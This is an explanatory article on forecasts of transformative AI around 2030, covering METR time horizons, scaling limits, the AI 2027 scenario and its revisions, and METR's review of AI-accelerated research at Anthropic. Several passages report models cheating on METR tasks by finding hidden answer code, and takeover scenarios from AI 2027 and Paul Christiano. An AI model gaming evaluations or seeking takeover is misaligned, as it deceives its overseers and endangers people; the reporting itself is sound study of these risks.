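# Expectations of transformative AI by around 2030, and the bets people make on them

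## What is being forecast, and why so many dates fall around 2030

An AI forecast is an estimate of how likely AI is to reach some level of ability by some date. Researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and many amateurs publish such forecasts, and a large share of those made in the 2020s put the decisive years close to 2030. Some people who believe these forecasts have changed how they invest, work, study and save, and a few have bet money against sceptics. However, people who name 2030 often have different events in mind.

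Most of these forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. There is no agreed threshold for it. Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, defines it as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses a looser test, which is beating humans at most tasks. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see it clearly from the valley and plan for it, but once they are inside, they can't agree on when they entered. In early 2026, Ord thought AI was already starting to enter this hazy stage.

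Transformative AI is defined by its effects. It is AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution, for good or ill. Ord's definition requires AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He prefers this threshold because most plans need to produce results before it is reached. AGI and transformative AI can come years apart. A model might do any office job in a demonstration while most firms are still rewriting their procedures, in which case a bet on AGI would pay out and a bet on economic growth would not. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, lists several other events people put dates on, including the death of everyone and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

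In AI forecasting, a timeline is a person's or group's probabilities for when AI will reach a stated milestone. People usually summarize it with a median date, the date by which they give the milestone a 50% chance of having happened. The median is not a deadline, and it is not necessarily the most likely year. Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In early 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at nearly everything, but he gave only a 27% chance of that happening by then. His median was 2030. He gave a 10% chance of it happening by 2027, and his probability didn't reach 90% until some time after 2050. Ord objects that most people who hear "2030" from such a forecaster take it as the date when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

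Every timeline implies a set of annual chances, each the probability that AI reaches the milestone in a given year if it has not done so before. These chances explain most of what follows about 2030.

The last term, recursive self-improvement, means that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up the research further. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Some writers reserve the term for a system that designs its successor without human help, which has not happened. Under the looser definition, self-improvement is a matter of degree, and by late 2026 people disagreed about how far it had gone.

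### METR's time horizon

Many arguments about the pace of AI rely on one measurement. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them, then sets the models the same tasks. It fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time the humans took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works, which is usually much less. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since 2024 it has doubled closer to every four months. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on its established set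 of tasks, and by September 2026 the best models had passed that mark, so the last firm value for the 50% horizon is only "more than 16 hours". At 80% reliability, Todd puts the horizon at about three hours.

A shortage of long tasks makes the top of the scale hard to measure. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January 2026, it had 228 tasks. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Models also cheat, for example by digging out hidden source code that contains the answer. In June, METR (2026) found that its measurement for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored such attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the newest update, came out on 20 November and adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

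### Vinge's 2030 and Kurzweil's 2029

The year 2030 appeared in forecasts long before anyone had such data. In March 1993, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived "before 2005 or after 2030". He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things "in the next thirty years" for thirty years, and a deadline stated that way moves back each time the promise is repeated.

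Vinge's range, which ended in 2030, was a wide guess based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He reported that most participants at an August 1992 workshop accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power, which would mean 2002 to 2032. A minority thought that single neurons might compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the machines of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude short of the brain's power. Good's earlier forecast already looked doubtful by then. He had thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century.

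The American inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the same kind of curve, computing power per dollar, to a more exact date. In his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with it by text and cannot tell it from a person. He had already bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that this would happen by then. He expected the singularity, the point of runaway change, in 2045.

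These old dates give the new ones less independent support than they seem to. Vinge gave 2030 as the latest date for superhuman intelligence, while Kurzweil gave 2029 as the date for convincing conversation. Both extrapolated hardware trends and said little about how anyone would write the software. Vinge's description of how his forecast might fail is still relevant, though. He wrote that hardware progress would level off if people couldn't automate the design work that sustained it. The present argument for 2030 also depends on whether design work can be automated.

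### The argument from inputs

Todd starts with two inputs to AI: computing power ("compute") and research. The compute used to train the largest models has grown more than fourfold a year, partly because companies spent more (about 2.5 times as much each year) and partly because chips improved and became better suited to the work. Research lets the same compute go about three times further each year. Multiplied together, these gains have increased "effective" compute about twelvefold a year. If that continued, a company could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4 by around 2028. That would match the increase from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, to GPT-4.

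Growth of this kind runs into several limits at about the same time.

Money is the least pressing constraint at first. The largest technology companies can afford a training run of about $10 billion. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions, which they could sustain only if AI earned trillions in revenue.

Chip production is harder to expand. Nearly all the leading AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Production of AI chips could grow quickly while they took over capacity previously used for mobile phones, but they now fill about half of the most advanced production. After one more doubling, growth will depend on new factories, which need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Todd thinks that from 2029, even with ASML working at full capacity, world chip output might grow by only 20% a year. With chips improving by 30% a year, total compute would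 then grow by about 50% a year, compared with its recent tripling.

Electricity supply sets a similar limit. At current sales, AI chips would draw at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would draw at least 40%.

The supply of researchers also limits progress. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress needs an ever larger workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the talent pool can't support that rate of growth for long. Todd estimates that if compute alone slowed, progress that used to take two years would take three to five. If workforce growth also slowed sharply, it would take five to seven. He draws on data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these inputs, and notes that a simple Epoch model of the delays involved also fits a gradual slowdown after 2028.

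If the inputs are growing fastest now, a breakthrough is most likely now, so the annual chance of AGI should peak before about 2030 and then fall. Todd claims that by some point between 2028 and 2032, either AI will have become good enough to pay for its own growth and do part of its own research, or progress will slow. He does not predict that AGI will arrive in 2030. His rough odds, absent a major pause, are 40% for transformative effects within the next few years, 30% for a slower arrival before 2036 and 30% for everything else. He adds that these numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

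### Objections and replies

The limits may be less firm than they look. Todd himself notes that electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the going rate for it. He also notes that TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the last five years, which customers with trillions in revenue could far exceed. If the limits give way, the fall in the annual chance would come later and 2030 would no longer stand out. But this depends on revenue continuing to grow. Leading AI companies take in about $100 billion a year, and the figure has more than tripled annually for over four years. Four more years of that growth would bring it to about $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of current world output. Because revenue would have to reach that size for the trend to continue, the trend is a weak basis for a forecast, even if it has held so far.

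The slowdown might also come sooner. Much of the recent rapid progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In 2024 this used a tiny share of compute, so companies could scale it up very fast. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that progress would fall back to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute and could grow only as fast as total compute. Todd agrees that reinforcement learning now takes more than half of training compute, but replies that researchers have found a new source of progress every year or two, just as the old one ran down. This doesn't guarantee that they will find another, but the predicted slowdown had not shown up by November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains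 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's latest update still found some abilities growing exponentially.

The objection Todd himself takes most seriously is that AI will become superb at part of people's work but remain a tool. Reinforcement learning needs answers that a computer can check quickly, as in mathematics and coding, but most jobs consist largely of vague, long-running tasks that depend on knowing the people and the history. If coding fills half of an engineer's week and AI makes it ten times faster, the same work takes 55% as long, so the engineer gets not quite twice as much done. Even instant coding would only double the engineer's output, because the other half of the job would take as long as before.

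There is decent evidence that AI does worse on messy work than on benchmarks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The usual reply is that AI is improving at messy work at a similar rate, so it will get there a few years later. METR has found similar growth in other fields, from different starting points. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, disputes this reply in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He used figures that OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI, and found that the length of real research task OpenAI's models could complete at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If that continued for years, the gap would widen and the reply would be wrong, but the data cover only four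 months.

Recursive self-improvement has the opposite effect, since AI that does research removes the shortage of researchers. Until recently this was almost all theory. Then METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR judged overall that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

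This is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop is real, but it has two weaknesses. It concerns tasks that are easy to measure, and according to the previous objection, those are the tasks AI does especially well. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust.

New laws, an agreement among the companies to slow down, or a conflict over Taiwan would push the dates back, and many forecasts assume that none of these will happen. Ord concludes that nobody should hold a narrow range of dates, because well-informed people have disagreed for years and each of them is sometimes right. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range that runs from three years to a hundred.

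### How a date moves

When the annual chance of arrival peaks early, the median date can still fall years after the peak. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2027 gives a 10% annual chance for each year from 2027 to 2030, and 3% for each year after that. The chance that the event doesn't happen in the first four years is 0.9⁴, or 66%, which leaves a 34% chance of arrival by the end of 2030. After that, the chance of no arrival shrinks by only 3% a year, so it takes nine more years to fall below one half, and the median date is 2039.

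Now let the years go by with no arrival, while the forecaster changes nothing.

| Nothing has happened by the start of | Chance of arrival by the end of 2030 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 34% | 2039 |
| 2028 | 27% | 2043 |
| 2029 | 19% | 2046 |
| 2030 | 10% | 2050 |
| 2031 | none left | 2053 |

The median has moved back fourteen years in four years, although the forecaster still believes all the original yearly probabilities. It moved so far because the likely years have passed and only the unlikely ones remain. To an outsider, the forecaster seems to keep postponing the prediction. If the probability were a steady 10% a year forever, the median would have moved back only four years, from 2033 to 2037.

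New evidence works differently, because it changes the yearly chances themselves. After METR's report on Anthropic, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi. The group uses that name for an AI that can fully automate AI research. Lifland had learned something about how fast the work was going, and no likely years had passed in the meantime. In the example above, raising the 10% to 25% on such news would raise the chance by the end of 2030 from 34% to 68% and move the median from 2039 to 2029.

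A year without transformative AI is weak evidence against short timelines. Someone who thinks the annual chance is equally likely to be 10% or 3% should, after four years without it, lower their probability for the 10% view from 50% to about 43%. A sceptic who points out in 2031 that nothing has happened will therefore have only a small point in their favour, since four uneventful years were more likely than not even on the 10% view. This also makes such forecasts hard to refute, which is a good reason to ask forecasters for their yearly probabilities as well as their median date.

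### What a dollar is worth afterwards

Anyone who bets on these dates has to allow for three outcomes. Little may change, as in Todd's slow case, where the world looks fairly normal for decades. AI may bring great wealth, perhaps with a century's scientific progress in ten years. Or it may bring catastrophe, possibly killing everyone. A timeline gives only the chance that something big arrives by a certain date, and the value of money depends on whether the result is wealth or catastrophe.

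If AI changes little, a dollar will buy about what it buys now, and people will need their savings and pensions as before. If a catastrophe kills the dollar's owner, it is worth nothing to them, and it may be worth nothing to survivors either if courts and banks are gone. If AI makes people very rich, a dollar will still buy things, perhaps more than it does now, but a person who already has plenty gains little from one more. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so somebody with ten times the income gets a tenth of the benefit.

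What people will pay for a bet on transformative AI can therefore differ from how likely they think it is. Suppose a woman gives a 60% chance to little change, 30% to transformative AI that multiplies her income by ten, and 10% to transformative AI that kills her. Ignoring interest, a ticket that pays $100 if transformative AI arrives is worth $3 to her today. The 30% chance of winning $100 while rich is worth $3 rather than $30, because each dollar would be worth a tenth as much to her, and the 10% chance of winning it when she is dead is worth nothing. A ticket that pays $100 if little changes is worth $60 to her. An observer who took the $3 price as her probability would infer that she gives transformative AI a 3% chance, when she gives it 40%.

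Her price depends as much on where her income comes from as on what she believes. If she lives on wages, and AI makes the world rich but takes her job and halves her income, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her in that world as it is now. The first ticket is then also worth $60 to her, even though her probabilities haven't changed.

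## AI 2027 and its authors' revised dates

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about the near future. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its AI models to help build the next one. By early 2027 OpenBrain's AI codes better than any human engineer. By the autumn it does the research too, and around the end of the year it is far more capable than people at almost everything. China has stolen one of the models and is a few months behind. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing and its AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and rebuilds its AI so that people can follow its reasoning. Humans keep control, though a very small group ends up with most of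 the power.

The authors picked 2027 because they thought it was roughly the most likely single year. But their medians at publication were later, so they thought the story's dates would more likely than not prove too early. Kokotajlo's median was 2028. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", the story's first big milestone, was 2030, as he recalled in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The group's forecasting model gave December 2028.

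### The first model and titotal's critique

The first model projected when METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, would be long enough for AI to count as a superhuman coder. In some runs, the horizon doubled at a steady rate. In others, each doubling took about 10% less time than the last, because the authors thought an AI that could handle month-long tasks would need few new skills to handle year-long ones.

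In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which especially attacked the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 50 months. The first ten take 33 months and the first twenty take 44, so making the required task a thousand times longer delays the forecast by less than a year. Under almost any definition, a superhuman coder then arrives within about four years. titotal thought that neither theory nor data justified such a curve, and that the model, run backwards, did not match METR's measurements of earlier AI systems.

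Lifland accepted some of these criticisms in a public reply, but still thought such models were worth building. In August 2026 he wrote that he had been right to set his own date later than the model's, to allow for mistakes nobody had noticed yet. By then he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth than December 2028.

### How the rebuilt model gets a date

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the delay came from the group's new assumption that AI would speed up research less in the years before it could do all the coding by itself.

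The new model forecasts when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model uses METR's data on how the time horizon has grown with effective compute, the combined measure of computing power and better methods described in the previous section. A forecaster chooses the time horizon an AC would need, and the model calculates how much effective compute that takes and when companies will have it.

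Adding feedback to the model moves that date closer. As AI does more of the coding, researchers run more experiments, effective compute grows faster, and the AI improves sooner. In the model, the remaining obstacle after AC is research taste, or judgement about which experiments are worth running. When AI has enough of that as well, it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and the company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on whether the AI's research improves faster than new discoveries get harder to make.

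A simple calculation without the feedback shows how much the forecast depends on the forecaster's assumptions. It starts from an 80% time horizon of three hours and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours. If an AC needs a horizon of three working years and the horizon doubles every 5.5 months, AI reaches that level in about five years. If an AC needs only one working year and the horizon doubles every four months, it takes just over three years.

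Kokotajlo made both changes in April 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that METR's revised measurements and its results for several new models supported a doubling time of about four months. Nobody has data on the horizon at which a company could do without its engineers, so the shorter threshold was a judgement call, which he made because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The update also gave a little weight to researchers inside AI companies who kept predicting, in private as well as in public, that AI would soon automate their work.

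### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the authors no longer wanted to depend on time horizons alone. They doubted that anyone could say which horizon an AC would have, or even whether any finite horizon was enough. They also acknowledged strong disagreement about whether the doublings would keep getting shorter, which had been titotal's main complaint. So they added two other ways of setting the threshold, and each author chose how to weight the three.

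Their favourite method uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at an AI company work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so they subtract 1 and assume the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an AC. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. That gives an AC in about May 2028.

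The starting value is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees gave an average of 4 in an internal survey in April. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the AC by a year, to about May 2029.

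The growth rate is also uncertain. Estimates from Anthropic's employee surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of two months. The authors adjusted this to about three and a half months because an unusually strong model had come out near the end of the period. They conceded that employees probably exaggerate, but exaggeration could explain such fast growth only if it had increased over time. Kokotajlo still chose a doubling time of five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the growth was slower.

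The other new method uses revenue. AI companies' revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The authors extended this relationship and guessed how much the leading company would earn once it had an AC. Revenue also depends on factors such as profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

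The industry's total revenue can mislead too. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Some of that acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, since it had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. The authors expected growth at the leading company to slow, and used a rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

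Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, although he had chosen the inputs before seeing the results. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one person chose all the inputs and the authors admitted that they might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed what they already believed. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August update, thought the model's forecast was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%.

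### The revisions in order

The milestone changes from row to row, so not all the dates in this table are comparable.

| When | Milestone | The authors' dates |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, slightly stronger than an AC | Early 2027 in the story; December 2028 in the model; Lifland's median 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | Kokotajlo's median late 2029; Lifland's early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028; Lifland's mid-2030 |
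| August 2026 | AC | Slightly earlier than in April |
| August 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
| 10 November 2026 | SAR | All the authors think it will probably arrive in 2027 |
| 10 November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028, depending on the author |

Lifland's median for full coding automation went from 2030 to 2032 and back to 2030 within a year. In December 2025, the authors moved their dates later because they had rebuilt their forecasting model, and in 2026 they moved them earlier because of new evidence. Little of the change came from medians drifting later simply because time passed and nothing happened.

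Since August 2026, the authors have estimated what would happen if AI development went as fast as the technology permits. Before then, their documentation implied that they allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but they had not thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. The November dates likewise assume that nobody substantially slows AI down on purpose.

The authors also grade the original story. They compare how fast quantities such as benchmark scores, computing power and the speed-up from AI have actually changed with how fast they changed in the story, then combine the results. In early 2026 they put actual progress at about 65% of the story's pace. In August they put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which quantities they included and how they combined them, and Kokotajlo used 75%.

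The authors convert a pace into a date by dividing a milestone's time from the start of the story by that pace. A milestone 20 months into the story would take about 27 months at 75% of the story's pace. Using this method, they put an AC in mid-2027 at 75%, and Kokotajlo put it in early 2028 at 60%.

Reality may not have sped up as much as the two grades suggest, because the authors also changed what they were grading. In August they dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power. They also counted some clear misses. Unlike in the story, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, and security at the American companies was worse. Their largest numerical error was on how much the public would care about AI.

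### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, was the main reason for that month's revision. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the report from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, headcounts, figures on how Anthropic used its computing power, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

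The full report ran to about 100 pages, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it, which they did. Among other things, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of what might hold progress back.

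Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other companies how to speed up too. He agreed with many of the conclusions, though he thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

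METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence, a figure of 1.9 from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, depends on which models METR counts. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's is higher because it includes models the company has not released. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

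When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make the comparison unfair to Anthropic. Which explanation is right matters a lot, because a speed-up of 1.4 would have surprised far fewer people.

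The 80% share that METR credited to AI was a guess about October 2026, and METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had put little thought into them and because faster individuals don't make the whole company equally faster. Staff also told METR that AI still worked mainly as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that AI would soon do more research alone.

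Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the faster progress might be limited to tasks a computer can grade. METR's staff disagreed about how to read the evidence. They saw nothing likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, but they had changed their minds about the possible bottlenecks several times during the work and were not confident in that conclusion.

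Anthropic had been more guarded in public. In a document published in August, it described the boost that AI gave its research as considerable but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. Either wording fits a range that includes values on both sides of two, but readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to a doubling.

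The distinction mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for how much AI speeds up its research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had objected that Anthropic's previous risk report overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before automating it fully. The AI Futures Project had played down the same possibility in December.

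### Why the speed-up surprised the model

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Progress was roughly 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounted for 80% of the extra 0.9. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gets this much help from AI about five months later, so on this measure real progress was ahead of the scenario.

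Three months earlier, in August, the authors had estimated that progress was slower than AI 2027 predicted, and the speed-up from AI had been one of the slowest quantities. The speed-up may have grown very quickly between August and November. But some of the change may only reflect a different source, because the August grade used the authors' own estimates and the November comparison used METR's.

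In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. On the figures in the previous section, computing power had been growing fourfold a year and research had been adding another threefold. If computing power keeps growing at that rate, research has to go about 2.6 times as fast for total progress to go 1.7 times as fast. Research involves much more than coding, and experiments still have to wait for computing power, so AI would need to speed up the researchers themselves by considerably more than 2.6 times. Yet on Kokotajlo's August numbers, AI would have been making engineers only about two and a half times as fast at coding by November.

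So either the model was wrong or METR's estimate was too high. The authors mostly blamed the model. They considered both wrong input values and missing parts, but called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. An obvious possible cause is that in December 2025 they reduced how much they expected AI to help before it could fully automate coding, and if METR is right, they reduced it too much.

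A result this unlikely should reduce anyone's trust in the model, if it is real. Suppose someone gave the model an 80% chance of being right and gave the other 20% to a rival model that put the odds of such a speed-up at 40%. If they became sure the speed-up had happened, they should lower the original model's chance to 29%. But nobody can be sure that it did. If AI again accounts for 80% of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total puts AI's contribution anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.6. Someone who trusted the August model should have suspected that the true figure was somewhat below 1.7.

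### The November dates and the replies to them

After the METR report, the authors estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
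| Extend the growth in the speed-up gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Use the researcher Tom Davidson's simple model of runaway software progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the August model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of it. If Anthropic's progress has been overestimated, several of the dates are too early. The February date has the weakest support, because the authors got it by discarding more than 96% of the runs of even their most aggressive model and relying on the rest. When they also required the remaining runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

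The straight-line method assumes the recent pace continues with no further speed-up from AI, and it still puts SAR in 2027. A critic who accepts METR's measurement therefore can't avoid an early date just by denying that the feedback will grow stronger. A better objection is that METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, but research taste is mostly about questions that don't have them.

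Zvi Mowshowitz accepts much of the argument but not the conclusion. On thezvi he put the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slowed AI down. He thought some people were overreacting to METR, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months. He also warned that a small error in the estimated rate of acceleration can change a forecast a lot.

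The authors estimated that AI was making progress 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast in November. The extra speed therefore grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. If that continued, AI would make progress ten times as fast by about November 2027. But nobody can measure the speed-up accurately enough to tell 1.2 from 1.3, and if the May figure was really 1.3, the doubling time is nearly five months and the tenfold speed-up arrives around May 2028.

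Other evidence suggests slower progress. Before METR's visit, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Ramez Naam's figures, which come from OpenAI, show slow progress at real research tasks. They measure something different from METR's estimate, so they don't refute it, but they make it risky to assume that what happened on Anthropic's benchmarks is happening in research everywhere.

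The authors answered some of these doubts in advance. They said their conclusions depended on METR being right, and noted that employees' reports might be too optimistic. They also said they might have made modelling errors because they had hurried to publish, but thought it very unlikely that any error would change the overall picture. They want the whole industry to pause because they believe companies are not on course to make a SAR safe, which gives them a motive to favour early dates. But in December 2025 they moved their dates years later, even though this weakened the case for urgency.

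Even if they are right, outsiders may not be able to tell. AC and SAR both depend on how a company would choose between its staff and its AI, and no company has to make that choice in public. The models behind METR's higher estimate were unreleased, so nobody outside Anthropic could have tested them. SAR could arrive in 2027 without anyone being able to confirm it until much later.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose organisation spun off METR, gave the most alarming response. In November 2026 he gave talks over three days and an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano said AI was on course for very rapid progress and might take over within six to twelve months, and that he called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. Twyman's *Why Humans Should Remain in the Loop* quotes him calling this "a severe risk", and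 notes that he is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

Christiano's warning is therefore not independent confirmation of METR's findings, and it doesn't give a median date. Someone who gave a 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year could reasonably call the risk severe and still think a takeover probably won't happen by then.

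## Crowd forecasts, expert panels and company heads

The AI Futures Project's dates come from a few people using one model. Other forecasts pool the opinions of hundreds or thousands of people, most of whom use no formal model. The best known are on Metaculus, a website where anyone can answer public forecasting questions and earn points for accuracy.

Metaculus has run two questions about AGI since 2020. Each forecaster spreads 100% of probability over the coming years. Metaculus averages everyone's latest forecast and reports the date at which the average reaches 50% as the "community median". The average gives recent forecasts far more weight than old ones, with the nth oldest weighted in proportion to e^√n. With 1,800 forecasters, the newest 85 or so forecasts carry nearly two thirds of the total weight, and the newest 200 carry more than nine tenths.

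### What Metaculus counts as AGI

The easier question is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). A single system has to meet four criteria:

- It holds a typed conversation well enough to win the silver Loebner Prize, a Turing-test contest last held in 2019.
- It scores at least 90% on Winograd schemas, short sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to.
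- It beats 75% of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college admission test, working from pictures of the pages and having seen fewer than ten SAT papers in training.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explores all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a much higher bar:

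- The system survives a two-hour conversation with judges who send it text, images and audio and try to unmask it with difficult questions.
- It controls a robot that assembles a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
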